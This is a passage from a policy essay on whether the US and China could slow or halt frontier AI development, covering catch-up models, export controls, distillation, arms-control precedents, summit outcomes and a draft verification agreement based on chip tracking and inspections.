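| 1.00 (equal compute) | none | 4.4 |

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so none of the figures in months is an empirical finding about China. Gan chose the constants in the equation to reproduce those two numbers, and the 81% follows from that choice. In a simpler version with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months, and 58% if it is eight. The equation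 is useful for identifying which facts would answer the question, above all how much of China's progress would continue if it had nobody to learn from.

National shares of compute give a rough check. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The follower in Gan's main example is far weaker, with its own research worth only 1.7% of the leader's compute. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower with China's share, roughly one-seventh of the US share, would have 37% of the leader's speed. That falls between the second and third rows of the table, so catching up would take around eight months.

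This estimate is crude because the shares cover all AI chips, including those that serve customers, and leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Compute may also be growing more slowly than Gan assumes, since Bogaart and colleagues found that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. The starting lag matters more. Using Raschka's lag of three months instead of six cuts the overtaking times by about half, to roughly six months for the follower that depends most on the leader and 2.6 months for the one with equal compute.

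### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down can stay ahead longer than one that halts. Diffusion stops helping the follower once the two are level, so the follower can't pass a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's main example, a leader at full speed puts half its compute into capability research, but 0.86% would be enough to stay in front. If it puts 0.5% into capability research and a quarter into safety research, it loses the lead after about 20 months.

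The 0.86% figure is low because the follower in that example has so little compute. If the follower had one-seventh of the leader's compute, the same formula would give a floor of about 7%, and if it had equal compute, the leader couldn't slow down at all. A leader near the floor would also have almost no lead left, and so almost no time to respond if the follower suddenly sped up.

When the leader slows down matters as well. Gan tested several domestic rules against a follower that keeps racing, and two of them raised the global risk of catastrophe while lowering the leader's own. One is a monthly risk ceiling, under which the leader slows down just enough to keep each month's chance of catastrophe below a limit. The other requires the leader's researchers to use a model that is a fixed number of months old. If the follower is ignored, the ceiling cuts the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe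 from 75% to 65%, and the older model cuts it to 68%. When the follower is included, the global probability of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% with the older model. The 75% is another of the scenario's assumptions, so the direction of the change is more informative than the size.

Both rules slow the leader late, when models are most capable and each month carries the most risk. The follower, which has no such rule and does less safety research, then catches up at a high level of capability. Under the ceiling, the leader's part of the global risk falls from 67% to 49%, but the follower's part rises from 13% to 47%. Global risk is much lower under a rule that spreads the delay over the whole period. It is 41% if the leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety throughout, though much of that improvement comes from the extra safety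 research.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from the other, for instance by defending against its systems. If both countries continue to the top, the global risk is 99% with no rule, 99% under the ceiling and 97% with the older model. The harmful effect disappears, but so does nearly all the benefit of these two rules.

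### What makes the lead longer or shorter

A leader can gain time by slowing the follower's own research or by reducing diffusion. In Gan's main example, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months to the 12 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months, and halving diffusion adds only 2.9. The follower's chips matter more when it learns less from the leader. For example, if China would need around eight months to close a six-month lead, Gan's formula implies that a small cut in China's own research would gain about three times as much time as an equal percentage cut in diffusion.

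**Chip export controls** affect a follower's own research. Until November 2026, they had a large loophole. The United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could use the same chips over the internet in data centres elsewhere. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that one Singapore data centre company, Megaspeed, was suspected of selling such access. On 16 November, the US government issued a rule restricting this remote access, which KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* described as the latest step to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips. Data centre operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that firm's analysis.

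It is too early to see the effect on Chinese models. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and running their finished models abroad. They would start with plenty of chips. The firm's data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China, and the new rule on renting doesn't take them away. The government could also change course. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, rated a middle path as more likely than either a transactional deal with China or strict enforcement of the controls.

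Critics object that controls push China to build what it can no longer buy. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that China was responding by trying to localize nearly every major segment of its chip supply chain. Chinese laboratories were also working to get more out of limited compute. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* treats the American effort to hold China back as self-defeating. Chan's testimony supports part of this objection, but he also named the controls, weaker domestic chips and less capital as reasons Chinese companies have less compute than their American competitors.

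Both effects can be real because they work at different speeds. Chinese companies could lose their rented chips within months, while a domestic chip industry takes years to build. The objection therefore matters little for a leader planning a halt of a few months, but it could be decisive for one that hopes to rely on its lead for a decade.

**Distillation** is one channel of diffusion. A company sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Decoder reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three and wants tighter restrictions on them, so it isn't a neutral source. Even if the count is right, it doesn't measure how much their models improved. Lambert noted in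 *Podcast #21* (2026) that Anthropic published its defences against distillation in October and OpenAI followed in November.

A halt alone wouldn't close this channel, because existing models could stay on sale and rivals could keep querying them. A leader that wanted the longest possible pause would also have to restrict access to its best models, which would reduce its revenue.

**Theft of model weights** would be far worse for the leader. In Gan's equation, knowledge spreads to followers at a steady rate, but a follower that stole the weights would catch up with a halted leader the same day. There is much less public evidence about theft than about distillation, and none of the measured gaps accounts for it. A company considering a long halt would therefore have to trust its own security, without being able to check whether a rival already had a copy.

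**Published research** also helps followers, but they can manage with surprisingly little of it. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. China's DeepSeek still released R1, an open model that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes as rivalling o1. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind. Knowing that a method works may help followers a good deal, even when its inventor keeps the details secret. A halt would reduce this help because the leader would have no new results for others to imitate.

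### Is the lead a limit on the slowdown?

The figures support Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, but only as a rule of thumb. Catching up would take longer than the lead if the follower learns most of what it knows from the leader, and less time if it has plenty of compute. At a seven-to-one ratio of compute, the catch-up time is somewhat longer than the lead, so the rule is slightly cautious.

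A leader that uses up its whole lead ends level with its rival, which is not what Amodei wants. In an earlier version of the argument, he left a margin, telling ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that, a quarter of the lead, on making its systems safe. A quarter of Raschka's 93-day general lead is about three weeks, and a quarter of the gap in hacking ability is six or seven weeks. OpenAI's suspension in September fits within either, but the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023 would last about twice as long as the entire general lead.

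Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but in *The Race to What?* (2026) he asks which capabilities count, how large a lead has to be, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. One of Gan's own results also suggests that a temporary lead may matter little. If the leader stands still for 36 months while the follower keeps going, the follower overtakes it, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The leader has far more compute, and the follower has nobody to learn from once it is in front. The result would be much less favorable to the leader if the follower had more than 1.7% of its compute. Losing the lead for a time is therefore a disaster only if the follower can do something decisive while ahead, which is easier to defend as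 an assumption for a model that can break into an opponent's computers than for one that scores a few points higher on an index.

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still proposes slowing down, maintaining export controls and seeking coordination with China, but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Better controls could eventually allow a longer slowdown. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's optimistic scenario for 2028 puts the United States 12 to 24 months ahead if it closes the loopholes in chip exports and cloud access and cracks down on distillation. A quarter of that lead would be three to six months.

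But Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than any of the gaps measured in 2026, and at least four times the shortest, which was three months. Even if the American companies all agreed to slow down, their lead alone would not safely give them that much time, and most of it would depend on China slowing down too.

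## Would rival governments agree to stop?

Bessent assumes that China would never join a slowdown. Supporters of coordinated restraint reply that scientists and governments, including bitter enemies, have given up dangerous work before. They have, but mostly when they had little to lose by stopping or when cheating was fairly easy to spot. They would certainly have a lot to lose by giving up frontier AI.

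### Five precedents

| | Parties | Ease of checking | Commercial value given up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75** | Molecular biologists, voluntarily | Informal, in a small field where people knew each other's work | Little, since there was hardly an industry yet | Held for about seven months, then gave way to safety rules |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975** | The US, the Soviet Union and dozens of others; now nearly every country | Very hard, and the treaty has no inspections | Almost none | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme until the early 1990s |
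| **US-Soviet limits on strategic missiles, from 1972** | Two | Easy for launchers, by satellite; hard for warheads | None | Launcher limits largely held, but warhead numbers kept rising for years |
| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | About two dozen countries at first; now all | Fairly easy, with few producers and a gas that scientists can measure in the air | Substantial, but producers could sell substitutes | Countries phased out about 99% of the main ozone-destroying chemicals |
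| **US gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17** | One government | Easy, through grant records | Little | Ended with a review process; never bound privately funded or foreign laboratories |

The AI employees who asked this July for a way to slow down resemble the biologists of 1974. That year, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. No accident had occurred, but they feared the resulting bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The moratorium was short, the field was small, and the scientists had a good idea of what would make it safe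 to start again. They also had little money at stake, since Genentech, the company that turned the technique into a business, was not founded until 1976.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then expanded its germ weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Former Soviet scientists later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too.

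A ban on frontier AI would share the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, which is that the same people and equipment can do both permitted and forbidden work. A data centre that serves customers can also train a new model. It is harder to hide than a fermenter, though, because it needs a great deal of electricity and many thousands of chips. The convention was also easy for the United States to accept, since it had already given up its germ weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones. Neither the US nor the Chinese government thinks it can do without AI.

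The missile agreements are the best evidence against Bessent's assumption, since the two sides deeply distrusted each other and still agreed. In 1972, they froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side could count the other's silos using satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. But the agreement didn't limit warheads, so both sides put several on each missile, and the total number of warheads rose. An AI halt that limited only the size of training runs would similarly encourage developers to make their models more capable through post-training.

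Countries gave up the most commercially in the Montreal Protocol, which cut production of CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. They began with a plan to halve production and tightened it as substitutes improved. Members could not trade in the chemicals with non-members, which removed much of the advantage of staying out. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund to help them switch. When emissions of one banned chemical began to rise again in the 2010s, scientists detected the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

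AI has a similarly small group of leading producers, and an AI agreement could copy the trade rules and the payments, but substitutes would be harder to provide. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, could sell a replacement, whereas an AI company under a halt could sell only the models it already had. AI also has no equivalent of the ozone hole, which British scientists reported in 1985 and nobody could seriously dispute by 1987.

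The gain-of-function pause is a precedent for one country stopping by itself. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It halted 21 projects and later let about half of them resume. In December 2017, it lifted the pause and began reviewing risky proposals case by case. The Sanders-Casar bill would also impose a pause that lasts until a review process exists. Washington could stop the virus research by withholding grants, but that would not stop frontier AI companies, which pay for their own work.

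None of the five cases combined two hostile great powers with a product worth trillions of dollars. The missile talks involved hostile powers, the Montreal Protocol involved a valuable product, and in both cases the parties could monitor most of what mattered from a distance. Members gave up little under the germ weapons treaty, but it still failed to restrain the Soviet Union because nobody could see inside the laboratories. Five cases can't prove a rule, and these five are famous partly because they led to agreements, which most arms races never did.

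### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman tried to explain why rival countries seldom agree to limit arms, even though there is nearly always a deal that would leave both better off. Arming is wasteful in the same way as war. If two countries each build a thousand missiles and end up level, they could have stayed level with a hundred each and kept the money.

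Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement requires enough openness to prove that each side is complying, and that this much openness can expose a country to attack. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns where the base is, what defends it and how strong the country really is. Suppose that openness runs from 0 to 1, that catching a cheat requires at least 0.6, and that a country becomes dangerously exposed above 0.4. No level satisfies both conditions, so there is no deal, even if both sides want one. If a better method of inspection could catch cheating at 0.3, any level between 0.3 and 0.4 would work.

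They found this problem in Iraq's dispute with weapons inspectors after the Gulf War, in the great powers' arms races between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These three cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Satellites helped with the missile limits because a photograph can show that a silo exists without revealing how to build the missile inside.

For AI, it seems very hard to share enough information to verify a halt without also exposing the country being inspected. To be sure that an American company had stopped, China would want to know how many chips the company had and what they were running. That knowledge would also help a spy who wanted to steal the model's weights. If China opened its own data centres, it would show the United States how far behind it was and which buildings to hit in a war. Knowing a rival's exact capabilities can also tempt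 both sides to cut corners on safety, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in their model of AI races. Engineers are working on ways to prove what a chip has been doing without revealing the code, and the prospects of an agreement depend more on their success than on goodwill.

In Coe and Vaynman's account, countries would agree to limit arms mainly to save money. Countries that agreed to halt AI might also be protecting themselves from their own systems, which would make a deal more valuable to each of them, but inspections would be just as revealing.

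### What Washington wants

Bessent has stated the American position most often and most bluntly. Early in September, he said at an event hosted by Breitbart that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A week later, he told members of Congress that the companies could "stop any time they want to" (News Radio 1200 WOAI, *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"*, 2026). When an interviewer asked him in October about executives who were calling for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026).

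These remarks are hard to reconcile with his claim that America can't pause, because America would be pausing if every American frontier company took his advice. He can safely give that advice only if he expects some of them to ignore it.

Trump rejected the September calls within days. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted "to keep it that way", and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. Around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, Trump said he did not want an AI safety deal with China, Stan reported. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

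So the American government is racing willingly. In the two-player example, each side preferred a joint pause to a race and feared only that the other would cheat, but a government that believes the winner takes everything, and that it is winning, prefers the race. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. That may well be right if the risk of catastrophe is high, but Trump has called warnings of an AI catastrophe a hoax, and even inspections of every Chinese data centre would not change his mind about that.

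Bessent does take some of the danger seriously. In New York in September, he and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed rogue AI agents and the use of AI by terrorists and other groups for cyber or biological attacks. He also complained to Axios that Chinese models were "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but lacked guardrails. This is a reason to want China to be more careful, which the administration has pursued separately from any slowdown.

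Events or the next president could change the position. Congress is less likely to change it, even though the Republicans lost heavily in November's midterm elections, because the president conducts negotiations with Beijing. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment also judged in September that Congress would probably not act in time, in a discussion with his colleague Scott Singer titled *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

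### How Beijing sees it

China's government also dismissed the September calls, but for a different reason. TechRadar reported that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them "fearmongering" and that Beijing said they came from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's essay, which started the exchange, had made the calls easy for Beijing to dismiss. He described China getting ahead as a "grave danger" to America and everyone else, and wanted to slow down only as far as America's lead allowed while keeping advanced chips away from China. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that China was supposed to stay behind.

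Chinese leaders have asked for more international rules than American leaders want. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. In Shenzhen, he asked the United States to work with China on preventing security risks from AI and keeping humans in control of it, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry account summarised by EconoTimes. These statements show that Beijing is willing to discuss the risk in public at the highest level, but they don't commit China to slowing down, and jointly written rules would suit the country that is behind.

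Chinese academics have examined the idea of a pause in more detail. On 17 June, Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a long and mostly sceptical reply to Anthropic's June paper. They stress that Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares to the public, at a valuation near a trillion dollars, and published its paper three days later. They also point out that the company's two "red lines" on military work, against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, don't stop it from helping American intelligence agencies against foreigners. The *Financial Times* had reported that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. Chinese officials therefore have some reason to hesitate before trusting the company's concern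 for humanity.

The Fudan researchers' practical objections matter more, because they would apply to a proposal from anyone. A company could announce that it had slowed down and keep improving its models internally. The US military had just arranged to run AI from eight companies on its classified networks, which foreign inspectors could not examine. Models also change within weeks or months, so several generations might appear while diplomats negotiated. The missile talks support this last objection. They began in November 1969 and took two and a half years to produce their first agreement, but missile silos changed little in that time.

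The argument that thousands of startups, universities and open-source developers make full coverage impossible is less convincing. A halt at the frontier doesn't need full coverage, because few organisations can afford to build a leading system from scratch. Small developers would matter later, once they could reach today's frontier cheaply. That would be a problem for a halt lasting many years, but probably not for one lasting a year.

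The researchers conclude that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". Bessent says something similar about China, and sceptics in each country can cite sceptics in the other as proof that the rival would not stop.

Mark Beall heard a remark in Beijing that may explain some of the resistance. He had told a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up their nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," as Beall recounted in May in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. Americans tend to remember arms control as a shared success, but a Chinese strategist may see it as something the losing side signed on its way to collapse. This was one conversation, reported by an American who favours a deal, so it can't show how widespread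 the view is.

Singer thinks Beijing's rejection reflects the current state of relations and could soften if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This seems plausible because the American executives endorsed pacing only after the attack on Hugging Face, and Chinese companies, which are some months behind, may not have had a comparable scare yet.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

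The U.S. and Chinese leaders met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet again in Miami in December. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, had urged them to use the September talks to explore pacing frontier AI development, but they agreed on something much smaller.

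The Chinese and US governments decided to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua, China's official news agency. Its report, *Urgent* (2026), gives the whole agreement in two sentences. The White House likewise announced a "bilateral communication channel", according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

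If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital network, the channel could help Beijing find out quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue would also let the two sides compare how they test advanced models. But the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted.

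Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favored at least "minimum guardrails" on AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese ministry's account, Xi called for coordination and Trump for cooperation, but EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in it. The agreement doesn't yet oblige either government to do anything, since Trump described it in a television interview without defining its main term.

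The more concrete result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At one point in the interview he said the rule covered "any military decisions", and at others only "major" military actions or operations. The difference is large, since a drone that picks its own target might break the first rule and comply with the second. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower version in Lima in November 2024, that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

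Both summits produced limits on how the two countries use AI or talk about it, but neither produced a halt or a slower pace. Both countries can keep building more capable models while observing those limits. Bessent made the same distinction when he said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead.

Smaller agreements could build the trust needed for a halt, but perhaps not soon enough. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they limited any missiles, and the habit of talking probably helped. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports a similar argument about farm trade from George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who said that an easy subject can build trust for harder ones. But if AI systems come close to automating AI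 research in the next few years, as the AI companies' own employees believe they could, nine years is too long to wait.

### Would China accept second place?

A freeze keeps every country where it is, so it appeals much less to the others than to the leader. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", so that refusing would hurt China enough to make it prefer a mutual deal. They call this bargain "trade throttling for pacing".

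Their premise has a historical precedent. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

Extending the two-player example shows how the threat would work. Suppose winning the race is still worth 4 to China and racing without winning is still worth 1, but a freeze that keeps China second is worth 2. Let q be China's estimate of its chance of overtaking the United States if it refuses the deal. Racing is then worth 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, and China refuses whenever q is above one third. Now suppose the United States threatens trade limits that would lower the value of racing by 1. If China is certain that the United States would impose them, racing is worth 3q, and China refuses only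 when q is above two thirds.

The threat is much weaker if China doubts it. If China thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington would impose the limits, the expected loss is 0.3, and China refuses at any q above 43%. These numbers are invented and leave out the risk of catastrophe, which would make a deal more attractive. But they show that the proposal depends at least as much on whether China believes the threat as on how much damage the limits would do.

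China has good reasons to doubt the American threat of limits. In recent years, it has reduced its dependence on the American market and has shown that it will hold back critical minerals and magnets that American industry needs, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. This worked in the autumn of 2025, when China paused its widest controls on rare earths and the United States shelved a new rule that would have extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The threatened limits would also hurt the United States. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, estimates that a sharp break with China's economy would cost more than a trillion dollars in American sales over ten years (McFaul, 2026).

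Advanced chips are the most obvious thing to withhold, because China's AI companies want them and the United States largely controls the supply. But Washington is already withholding the best ones, and it tightened the rules again three days before the Shenzhen meeting without asking for a slowdown in return. It could still offer to relax the rules, but that offer may be worth less than it was. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, as they tried to build their own. In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Charles Sun (2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen China's AI drive, because they push companies that are short of resources closer to the government's priorities. Sun thinks the usual debate over export controls overlooks this.

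So a threat might well make China more determined to race and more certain that a slowdown was meant to contain it. This objection doesn't undermine Goldstein and Salib's premise, which I think is their more important contribution.

If second place is the obstacle, the United States could offer China a better deal instead of threatening it with a worse outcome for refusing. Both countries could agree to stop at the same level, with China free to catch up first. In the example, the deal would then be worth 3 to China, as in the original joint pause, and China would refuse only if q were above two thirds, the same threshold as with a fully believable threat. Earlier agreements included concessions of this kind. The 1972 missile agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers against 1,054 for the United States, which was ahead in other respects, and the Montreal Protocol gave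 poorer countries extra time and money. Washington, however, would have to give up a lead that Trump has promised to keep.

### What other countries could add or block

A halt that bound only the United States and China would give their companies a reason to move chips and researchers to a third country, and that country a reason to welcome them. Other countries have together received about 18% of the world's AI compute since 2022, nearly twice China's share, according to the Epoch AI figures behind the catch-up estimates. No single one of them has close to that much.

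Some other governments could make a halt much easier to enforce. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory. If these governments joined an agreement, they could block supplies to anyone who stayed out, much as Montreal Protocol members refused to trade in CFCs with outsiders. If they didn't join, their companies could keep selling, which would also weaken an American threat to cut off China's supply.

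Countries without such suppliers have less power. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University in Australia, argues that these countries can't enforce a pause but can bring the rivals together, draft standards in neutral language and lend them legitimacy. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Amir doubts that a pause is achievable, because each side would have to slow down without knowing whether the other had. He would rather work on rules that each country has reason to follow whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal force and crisis communication between the major powers.

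Those are the two subjects on which Trump and Xi made progress, which counts in Amir's favour. Crisis communication fits his description well, since nobody gains from starting a war by mistake. Human control over lethal force fits it less well. Amir writes that AI can cut the time for military decisions from hours to minutes, and an army that waits for a person to approve each strike may lose to one that doesn't. Commanders would need a way to check whether the enemy was also keeping humans involved.

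## Could a secret violation be detected in time?

A halt on frontier development would raise the same problem, though inspectors would have something more tangible to look for than an officer's decision. Each country would want to know whether the other was secretly training a more capable model, and would have to find out early enough to respond. A secret return to development is usually called a breakout. The response window is the time the other party has to act before the breakout becomes decisive.

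### Why inspectors would start with the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and the electricity to run them, which are harder to hide than research ideas. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 factories can make the most advanced chips. With so few factories, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

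Large data centres are also hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) measure a data centre's computing power in H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. They think the size and electricity use of a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s would reveal it, and that intelligence services could probably find one equivalent to 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

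Better algorithms are eroding this advantage. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three, few enough that intelligence services might well miss them. A single invention can have a similar effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The 2024 estimate predates AI systems that write most of a laboratory's code, so the current rate may be higher.

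Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several sites. A company would normally choose the cheapest arrangement, but a government hiding a project might be willing to pay more. Scher and Thiergart warn that a large run might be split across sites with around 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

The chips already in use are another problem. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that there were millions of them, and knew of no central record of where they were. They now include the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China. Scher and colleagues argue that this old stock will still matter as new chips are produced, because the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips. A hidden cluster big enough for a forbidden training run stays big enough no matter how many other chips are built.

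### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the full text of an agreement to halt frontier AI. The United States and China would sign first and form a council to run it, with a technical body to coordinate inspections. Either country could veto any decision. Other countries would have to join too, because the next most advanced country might otherwise reach the frontier within a couple of years. They would have a reason to join, since members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

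The main rule limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Anyone may train freely below 10²² operations (a one followed by 22 zeros). Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. Training above 10²⁴ is illegal.

This ceiling is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, and China's DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. Scher and colleagues set it there because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they expect better algorithms to make models below the ceiling more capable. Existing models could stay in use, but developers couldn't put more than 10²³ further operations into improving one. This limit closes a gap like the one that let both sides add warheads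 under the 1972 missile agreement.

Within 120 days, every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a forbidden run on a cluster just under the limit would be impractically slow. But after three years of algorithmic progress at the estimated rate, the same chips could produce a model as capable as the one from the two-year run in about four weeks.

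The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. It would ban work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on more powerful AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Each country could interview the other's researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

A country that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no right to refuse a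 challenge inspection, although no country has yet used that procedure. A veto would look suspicious, which may help somewhat. Apart from that, each country would have to rely on its own spies.

A country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Penalties begin with extra monitoring and sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of a country trying to build superintelligence, and the others would agree not to treat the attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better. That might be true against a small country, but it is much harder to believe that the United States would bomb a data centre in China, or China one in Virginia, when both have nuclear weapons. A threat to restart development would be more believable between those two.

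A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions.

They acknowledge other weak points too. Neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and the numbers in the draft are best guesses. A new way of building AI that needed far fewer chips would escape many of the checks, and as long as the chips exist, a country that abandoned the agreement could move quickly. They say a repressive government could also misuse the monitored buildings and the tracking of researchers, although they think an unrestrained race would concentrate power even more.

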